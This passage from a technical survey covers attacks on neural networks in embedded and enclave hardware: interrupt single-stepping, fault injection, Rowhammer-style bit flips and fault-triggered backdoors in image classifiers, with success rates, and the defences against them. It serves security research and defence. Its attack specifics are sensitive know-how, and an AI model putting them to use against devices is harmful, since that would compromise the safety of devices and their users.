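Kiri and colleagues suggest a similar extension to VECODI. The device would lock the program and the table of interrupt handlers against changes during an inference, and include a hash of the table in the proof. A verifier could then check afterwards whether the device had used the expected handlers, and reject the result if it had not. This check would come too late to stop an unexpected handler from copying the weights while the region was open, so the extension would need a further safeguard to keep them secret.

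### Code without telling branches

If code runs the same way whatever the weights are, an interrupt at any point reveals nothing about them. Most of a network already runs this way, so defenders can focus on the few functions that don't.

ReLU is the simplest of these. Instead of branching on the sign of a number, the program can build a mask from it. Take an 8-bit integer x and let s be eight copies of its sign bit. Then

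ReLU(x) = x AND (NOT s)

where AND keeps a bit only if it is 1 in both numbers.

| x | Bits of x | s | NOT s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00000101 | 00000000 | 11111111 | 00000101, which is 5 |
| −5 | 11111011 | 11111111 | 00000000 | 00000000, which is 0 |

The processor executes the same instructions in both cases, so an attacker who counts them or watches the branches sees no difference. The final search for the highest score can similarly use an instruction that selects one of two values without a jump.

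Functions that read a precomputed table take more work to protect, because the address they read depends on the secret value. A program can hide this address by reading the entire table and keeping only the required entry. An 8-bit input then takes 256 reads instead of one.

Spielman and colleagues recommend that developers of machine learning libraries adopt these techniques, which cryptographic libraries have long used. They consider limits on queries and inputs useful additions, but argue that a library should be safe without them.

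A developer can't confirm this safety from the source code alone. As with ReLU in TensorFlow Lite Micro, compiler settings can determine whether a line becomes a branch. Some libraries also contain several versions of a function and select one by checking which instructions the processor supports. Inside an SGX enclave, the untrusted operating system typically supplies that information, so it can cause the library to select a version that leaks.

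Code without branches can still leak information through instructions such as division, which take longer for some numbers than for others. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* addresses timing on small chips. Networks with 8-bit weights have an advantage here because they mostly use integer additions and multiplications and can avoid software floating-point routines.

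The response to M-Step was also to fix the program. Mbed TLS repaired the two routines that had leaked RSA keys, and warned that these routines were most probably vulnerable to similar attacks on Intel and AMD processors too. The repair therefore helps on several kinds of hardware, but it does not stop an attacker from single-stepping a device with TrustZone-M.

For other programs that call the inversion routine on secret data, Mbed TLS recommends blinding, which masks the secret with a random number. Blinding suits cryptography better than neural networks, because multiplying a neuron's sum by a random positive number would not change its sign, which a branching ReLU reveals. Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues (2025) note in *OBELIX* that randomisation works only for certain algorithms and takes a lot of manual effort.

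### Hiding which code is running

Removing branches still leaves the architecture exposed. Obelix, the tool that Wichelmann and colleagues built, tries to hide both the data and the program.

One defence is a compiler extension that divides a program into small blocks that look alike to an attacker who single-steps them. It stores the blocks and the program's data in oblivious RAM, which disguises where each access goes. To run a block, the program copies it from oblivious RAM to a fixed address. The attacker sees similar blocks running at the same address and can't tell which one is running.

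An earlier tool, Obfuscuro, made every block 64 bytes long. That was enough against an attacker who watches the cache, because such an attacker can't distinguish anything smaller. But blocks of equal size can contain different numbers of instructions, and an attacker who single-steps the program can count them. Obelix therefore also makes the blocks match in their instructions and in how long those instructions take.

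The simplest oblivious RAM reads every block whenever the program needs one. If a model fills 1,222 blocks of 64 bytes, like the 78,208-byte example used earlier for authentication tags, fetching each block once would take almost 1.5 million reads. Path ORAM stores the blocks in a tree, reads a single path through it for each request, and then moves the requested block to a new random position. This scales much better but needs extra memory for the tree and for a record of each block's position.

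Wichelmann and colleagues describe Obelix's performance overhead as "considerable". They designed it for processors with SGX, AMD's SEV or Intel's newer TDX, and no version for microcontrollers appears to exist. Few owners of small devices would need one. If the architecture is already public, removing the branches that depend on secrets achieves most of the benefit with far less overhead.

Obelix also adds fresh data to each memory write to prevent a leak that branch-free code can make worse. Some server processors encrypt memory without version numbers and let a hostile operator read the encrypted data. A branch-free program often writes to an address whether or not the value has changed, and the operator can tell which happened by checking whether the encrypted data changed. This leak does not arise on TrustZone-M, where the Normal World cannot read secure memory.

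### Intel's AEX-Notify

A defence can change the processor rather than the program to make single-stepping harder. Intel did this with AEX-Notify, an optional SGX feature that Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023) presented.

Single-stepping on SGX depends on making the next instruction slow, because an interrupt never arrives at exactly the intended moment and the attacker needs a target that lasts long enough to hit reliably. With AEX-Notify, an enclave that resumes after an interrupt first runs a short routine that loads everything the next instruction needs into the processor's caches. The instruction then finishes quickly, so the next interrupt usually misses it. The routine also adds a random delay to stop the attacker from working out whether an interrupt hit the routine or the program itself.

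This prevents attackers from reliably advancing one instruction at a time, but *AEX-NStep* showed in 2025 that they don't need to. The researchers ran their own code on the same core as the enclave, which let them tell, with a small error rate, which interrupts had hit the preparation routine. They discarded those, counted the rest and averaged the counts over many runs.

In one test, an enclave compared a secret six-letter word with the attacker's guesses and stopped at the first wrong letter.

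| Protection | Interrupts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | Under 1 second |
| AEX-Notify | 3,493,950 | 8 hours |

*Results from* AEX-NStep.

With AEX-Notify, the attack needed almost 48,000 times as many interrupts. This is a real obstacle, but a determined attacker can wait the eight hours it takes. The attack's accuracy also depends on how much the branches differ. With 40 measurements for each guess, it identified the right branch about 70% of the time when the branches differed by one instruction, 85% when they differed by three and 95% when they differed by six.

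Averaging works only if the secret stays the same from run to run. For secrets that change, the researchers timed their interrupts so that a longer branch produced an extra interrupt. They used this to find rare, weak random numbers in digital signatures. Finding enough of these numbers took 922,933 signatures over five hours and 42 minutes, and calculating the private key from them took another two minutes.

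A network's weights stay the same from run to run, so AEX-Notify alone can't guarantee their secrecy if the code has branches that depend on them. *AEX-NStep* does not demonstrate an attack on a network. Its method also needs a second program on the enclave's core, which an owner can prevent by switching off hyperthreading, the feature that lets two programs share a core. Intel already advises this for related weaknesses, but doing so slows the whole machine.

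Intel's TDX, which protects entire virtual machines, reacts when one makes suspiciously little progress between interrupts. Researchers have bypassed this check by manipulating the processor's speed. Attempts to detect attacks from an unusual rate of interrupts have had trouble distinguishing them from normal activity.

### What would carry over to microcontrollers

AEX-Notify has no counterpart on TrustZone-M, and copying it would probably give less protection there. It relies on interrupts arriving a little early or late, but the precise timers of Cortex-M chips let an attacker time interrupts more accurately. Adding a random delay might still help, but an attacker could average over repeated runs, as on SGX.

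Monitoring the interrupt rate may work better on a small chip. Even a fast timer tick of 0.1 milliseconds interrupts a 110 MHz processor only once every 11,000 cycles, while single-stepping interrupts it every few cycles. The Secure World could count interrupts during an inference and stop the inference if there were far too many. This limit would miss attacks that use only one interrupt per run, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately to keep the device from working.

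Changes to the processor could protect more. Busi and colleagues designed a remedy for Sancus, the small processor in their password example. The remedy adds waiting time before the handler starts and after the program resumes, so that neither delay depends on the interrupted instruction. They proved, for a mathematical model of the processor, that interrupts then give an attacker no additional information about the protected program. Manufacturers would have to build this into new chips, so it can't protect devices that customers already own.

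## Corrupting inference through interrupts, faults and altered memory

An attacker can make a device decide wrongly without learning its network's weights. If a car's network should report a pedestrian, a late or missing answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one. An attacker can spoil a result in four ways, only two of which are possible with an interrupt alone.

| Way to spoil the result | What an interrupt contributes | What else the attacker needs |
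|---|---|---|
| Delay it past its deadline | Enough by itself | Nothing |
| Stop the inference halfway | Enough, if the handler never returns | Nothing |
| Change data during a pause | The pause | Write access to the weights, input or partial results |
| Make the processor skip or miscompute an instruction | Nothing, because the processor restores its state afterwards | A physical fault, or write access to the saved state |

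Every interrupt delays inference. In the TrustZoneTunnel experiment, interrupts meant only for spying slowed LeNet-5 by a factor of 44. TrustZone does not guarantee that protected code finishes on time, and the threat models of STML and TZ-LLM exclude denial of service. VECODI prevents these delays by disabling interrupts during inference, but hostile software could still keep the inference from starting.

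An interrupt handler that never returns stops the inference partway through. In TensorFlow Lite Micro, the application waits for the network to finish, so it would get no result rather than a partial one. The harm depends on how the rest of the device responds. A motor controller might shut down safely, while a program that keeps reading the last stored result might act on an outdated one.

To change the network's output, the attacker has to change something in memory. A hostile interrupt handler could do this on most microcontrollers, because few developers restrict which memory each piece of code can write to. If the network runs in the Secure World, the handler of a Normal World interrupt can't reach its data. The ISC-FLAT paper showed that a handler able to write to the paused program's saved state can also make the program skip instructions without any physical fault.

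No one appears to have published an attack in which interrupts changed a neural network's output on a small device. The closest experiments used either interrupts on servers or physical faults on small devices.

### Interrupts that changed results on servers

*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara et al., 2024) attacks confidential virtual machines, which protect a customer's programs from the server's operator. The operator's software still delivers interrupts to the virtual machine. A timer interrupt leaves the paused program's data unchanged, but some other interrupts start handlers meant to change it. For example, a scientific program may have a handler that replaces the result of an impossible division with a special value. If the operator sends the matching interrupt when no such error has occurred, the handler overwrites a correct value.

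Researchers sent all 256 possible interrupts to a test program. Twelve affected it on AMD's SEV-SNP, but only one did on Intel's TDX. The attack bypassed authentication in OpenSSH and sudo on both systems. On SEV-SNP, it also changed the results of statistical and text analysis. A Linux update blocked the interrupt that worked on both systems, but SEV-SNP was still vulnerable to the others in March 2024.

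This evidence covers only servers. The attack needs an operating system inside the protected environment whose handlers alter a program's data. On TrustZone-M, a Normal World interrupt starts a Normal World handler, which cannot write to secure memory.

### A single fault on a microcontroller

Physical faults can make a processor skip an instruction or corrupt a value even if the attacker has no access to its memory. Attackers cause these faults with a short electromagnetic pulse near the chip, a laser, or a brief disturbance of the power supply or clock signal.

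Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues tested single faults on a Cortex-M4 in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (2023). Their network had 70,914 parameters, stored as 8-bit integers, and sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes. Without faults, it classified 77 of the 100 test images correctly. The original network had reached 91% on a larger test set, but the software on the chip sometimes produced numbers too large for its integer format.

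The damage depended on which part of the network the fault hit. A fault that cut the first layer short could reduce accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. In simulations, however, skipping almost half of that layer's filters reduced accuracy only slightly, presumably because the network had more filters than it needed. A fault in the bias of one neuron lowered accuracy to between 26% and 56% and pushed many images towards the same class. Faults in ReLU did less harm, leaving accuracy at 74% when caused by a laser and 61% when caused by electromagnetic pulses.

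When the network skipped nearly all of its first layer, it repeated its previous answer, because the old intermediate results were still in RAM. A face recognition lock with this flaw might admit a stranger straight after an authorised person. Gaine and colleagues recommend clearing the RAM between inferences. Judging by the clearing time reported in *UnTrustZone*, this would take less than a millisecond on a small chip.

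The team put the cost of its laser equipment at about €100,000 and that of its electromagnetic equipment at €30,000. A laser attack also requires opening the chip. In both cases, the test program signalled when to inject the fault, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard the timing would be on a commercial product.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, avoided that shortcut by working out the timing from the chip's power use. They disturbed the clock of another Cortex-M4 while it computed the network's final output. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 95.88% to 16.09%, and the network classified most images as 0. (The paper also mentions 1,069 correct answers out of 10,000, which would be 10.69%.)

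A second network classified inputs as 0 or 1. The fault reversed nearly all its answers, so its accuracy fell from 100% to 1.2%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. An attacker could therefore predict the network's wrong answers, which is more useful than making its output random.

### Faults in a separate accelerator

In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues attacked the accelerator whose host DeepFreeze had targeted. They ran a small network for handwritten digits. Because they did not know how the chip carried out its calculations, they searched for weak spots with ten million electromagnetic pulses. Most of the resulting faults were failures such as crashes rather than wrong answers.

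When the successful faults were repeated, 21% of attempts over 100 repetitions caused a misclassification, 32% caused a system error and 47% had no useful effect. These conditions had already worked during the search, so a first attempt on an unfamiliar device would probably succeed much less often. The attacker also had no control over which wrong answer the network gave.

One kind of successful fault turned a value such as −1.5 inside the network into a number near 2,046, which overwhelmed the values around it. In other cases, about 300 values in the first layer changed slightly, but the network still answered correctly. The size of an error can therefore matter more than the number of values it affects.

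### Faults that trigger a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when a certain trigger appears. The trigger is usually part of the input, such as a sticker on a road sign. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, July 2026) uses a physical fault as the trigger instead. The fault reliably produces a particular wrong value during inference, which activates the backdoor.

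This attacker must also tamper with the model before it reaches the device, by influencing its training or editing the finished weights, because the fault alone has little effect. It changes a single byte, and ordinary models kept their normal accuracy when the team applied it.

The experiments used 8-bit networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 on Cortex-M4 chips. Electromagnetic pulses produced the value that triggers the backdoor in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts. Disturbing the power supply of a second board produced it in 32.2% to 100% of attempts. Whenever the value appeared, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer.

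If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In one test, the success rate per attempt, p, was 13%, which predicts a 75% chance of success within ten attempts; the observed figure was 76%. At the lowest rate, 5.8%, ten attempts would succeed only 45% of the time. These odds may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying a door lock, but not for one who has a single chance as a car drives past.

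Common backdoor detection tools mostly missed this backdoor when its trigger was deeper in the network. With the trigger in the input image, all four tools tested detected the MNIST backdoor and three detected the CIFAR-10 one. With the trigger in the second convolutional layer, one tool detected the MNIST backdoor and none detected the CIFAR-10 one. Most of these tools search for a suspicious pattern in the input, which a trigger in a deeper layer leaves unchanged.

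The test program helped time the attack, as in the experiments by Gaine and colleagues. Hommes and colleagues expect an attack without this help to be harder but still possible.

### Why one chosen bit can do more harm than many random ones

A fault during a calculation usually corrupts one inference, but a changed weight or instruction affects every inference until the device reloads the original. Many attacks that alter memory rely on Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of DRAM disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. An ordinary program can sometimes cause these flips without permission to write to the affected memory.

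Random errors in recovered weights often do little harm, but an attacker who knows the model can choose which bits to flip. If L measures the network's error, a small change Δw in one weight changes it by about

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) · Δw

where ∂L/∂w is the sensitivity of the error to that weight. For most weights this sensitivity is close to zero. Random changes also push the result in different directions and partly cancel out. A chosen flip can combine a sensitive weight with a large change.

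*The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) summarises two simulated bit-flip attacks. In networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, flipping one chosen bit could reduce accuracy by over 90%. In networks with weights of 4 to 8 bits, flipping about 13 chosen bits reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

Yan, Qiu and Zhang estimate in *ObfusBFA* that fewer than 0.01% of bits are critical in this way. If one bit in 10,000 is critical, 100 random flips have about a 1% chance of hitting a critical bit.

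Changes to the program code can also disrupt inference. Yan and colleagues reversed, one at a time, the 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematical library that many networks use. Only 85 of these changes lowered the accuracy of an image classifier, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout.

In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues found far more critical bits in networks compiled into stand-alone programs. On average, 2.88% of the bits in the program code could each reduce the network to guessing if flipped. About four-fifths of these bits made it give the same answer to most inputs. Much of the gap between the two studies is probably because they counted different things. A compiled network contains little unused code, whereas a general library has many routines that a given network never calls.

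Chen and colleagues conclude that quantisation makes no notable difference to attacks on code, but their counts of critical bits are more mixed. The number fell by 60% and 66% in two quantised networks and rose by 31% in a third. All three still had more than 11,000 critical bits, so quantisation would not protect them.

Rowhammer affects DRAM, so it threatens single-board computers more than microcontrollers that keep everything in flash and SRAM. An attacker would need another way to alter the bits stored on those microcontrollers. Hommes and colleagues cite experiments in which a laser changed weights as a Cortex-M3 read them from flash. Malware that can already write to the model can alter it without inducing a fault.

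### One pulse on an embedded memory chip

Breier and colleagues used real embedded hardware to test how the number format affects the damage. They stored four image classifiers on a memory chip in four formats and disturbed the chip with a low-cost electromagnetic pulse generator. Unlike the attacks above, this one changes many bits at once, and the attacker does not choose them individually.

After a single fault, the models with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy. The integer models generally did much better. The most resistant case the paper highlights is the 8-bit version of VGG-11, which still ranked the correct class first for about 70% of images and in its top five for about 90%.

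The density of errors was broadly similar in all four formats, so the difference lies mainly in what the altered bits represent. The team paid particular attention to bytes that had become all 1s or nearly so. In a floating-point number, an exponent of all 1s stands for infinity or "not a number", and one "not a number" makes every sum that includes it "not a number" too. An 8-bit integer of all 1s stands for −1, a small weight.

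Quantisation thus limits the damage from a crude pulse, but it protects much less against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. In the simulations, flipping about 13 bits was enough to disable a quantised network.

### Checks that detect or resist corruption

Huckelberry and colleagues concluded in 2024 that developers of small devices could do little against fault injection except choose a robust microcontroller. Later experiments suggest that software checks can help too, at least against a single fault.

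| Defence | Tested on | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output checks, by Lee, Kim and colleagues | Microcontroller | Flagged 92.56% of attempts; 0.25% ended in a wrong answer | The checked functions took about 89% longer |
| Repeated copying, by Hommes and colleagues | Microcontroller | Flagged 21.4% of attempts; no fault succeeded | No time reported |
| Michscan | Microcontroller | Detected all 1,200 altered models | Five test inferences per check and a power sensor |
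| BitShield | Server, with simulated attacks | Stopped 97.51% of attacks | 2.47% slower on average |
| ObfusBFA | Ordinary computer | Kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of normal in untargeted attacks | From 13.2% faster to 5.0% slower in tests of protected code |

*Michscan, BitShield and ObfusBFA are described below.*

Lee, Kim and colleagues protected the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities. Their version checks that every step has run and that the probabilities add up to 1, and the device stops if either check fails. The protected function took almost twice as long, but it accounts for only a small part of an inference.

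Of 10,000 attempts against the protected network, 744 escaped detection and 25 of those gave a wrong answer. This 3.4% error rate is slightly below the network's normal 4.1%, so the faults may have caused few or none of these mistakes. However, the checks cover only the final function. A fault in an earlier layer can produce wrong scores that still turn into valid probabilities.

Hommes and colleagues protected the step that copies data by carrying it out twice with different random numbers. For each value x, the program picks a random number r and computes

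(x + r) − r

The result should equal x both times. If the two results differ, or the stored copy doesn't match them, the program reports a fault. Of 500 attempts, 21.4% triggered a fault report and none produced the attacker's value. The other attempts presumably had no effect, so 21.4% should not be read as a detection rate.

Two well-timed faults could defeat this check, although the team's equipment could not deliver them quickly enough. The method replaces one instruction with ten, so Hommes and colleagues expect that extending it to the network's multiplications would make inference about ten times slower. A developer would therefore have to choose which steps to protect.

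### Detecting a changed model from its power use

In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) check a model for lasting changes without reading its weights. Before deployment, they record the device's power consumption 500 times as the network processes a fixed test input. Later they run the same input again and measure how closely the new recordings resemble an original one. A statistical test then estimates how likely the differences would be if the model had not changed.

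The evaluation of Michscan used four small models on a Cortex-M4. Some altered versions had backdoors, some were retrained on wrong labels, and others had four changed weights in the last layer. With five recordings per check, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of unaltered ones.

With only three recordings, Michscan was unreliable. It detected between 9% and 27% of the models with changed weights, depending on the network, and raised false alarms in 26% to 77% of checks on unaltered models. Paul and Zuzak made all the changes in software, so the experiment tested whether Michscan detects an altered model, but not whether it withstands a physical attack.

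Because the check uses a fixed test input, it would miss a brief fault that affects only one real image. Each device also needs its own reference recordings, and the owner must repeat them after every model update. A failing component or a change in the surroundings can also set off the alarm.

On devices with external memory, authentication tags can detect changed weights before the network uses them, but they don't cover faults in the calculation that follows. VECODI's signed proof of an uninterrupted inference doesn't cover such faults either, because its threat model excludes fault injection.

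### Defences tested on larger computers

BitShield protects networks compiled into standalone programs. It checks whether the network reaches its decision normally and ties that check to a checksum of the program code. An attacker who changes the code to disable the check also changes the checksum, which disturbs the calculation.

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on a server processor with 7,500 simulated attacks by attackers who knew how the defence worked. The headline figure of 97.51% counts both the attacks BitShield detected and those that failed for other reasons. BitShield detected 63.1% of the attacks while the network was running. In another 32.5%, the attacker couldn't find usable bits to flip, and in 1.9% the flips did too little damage to count as a success. The defence stopped every attack on the code and 92.52% of those on the weights.

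The slowdown averaged 2.47%, but it was below 1% for one family of networks and 8.22% for the network with the most classes. The method has to be built into the program at compilation. This suits microcontrollers that run compiled networks, but nobody has reported the method's memory use or speed on one.

ObfusBFA moves the critical bits to unpredictable places by inserting operations that do nothing, or parts of the network that don't affect the answer. It doesn't try to detect an attack, but an attacker who aims at the old locations effectively hits random bits. In tests, accuracy stayed exactly at its normal level under attacks on code and fell by at most 2.8 percentage points under untargeted attacks on weights.

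Yan and colleagues report that ObfusBFA stopped all attacks in a direct comparison with BitShield, which stopped 97.9%. ObfusBFA also ran 0.55% faster than the unprotected program, while BitShield ran 8.22% slower. The comparison used the network on which BitShield had its largest slowdown, so ObfusBFA's speed advantage is at its greatest here.

Moving ObfusBFA to a microcontroller would be difficult. Yan and colleagues suggest rearranging the program about every ten minutes, because an attacker could learn each new layout. This takes less than a second on a computer. A microcontroller that runs its program directly from flash would have to rewrite the flash each time, which would eventually wear it out. Hiding the location of critical bits would also give little protection against an electromagnetic pulse like the one in the memory chip experiment, which caused damage without being aimed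 at any particular bit.
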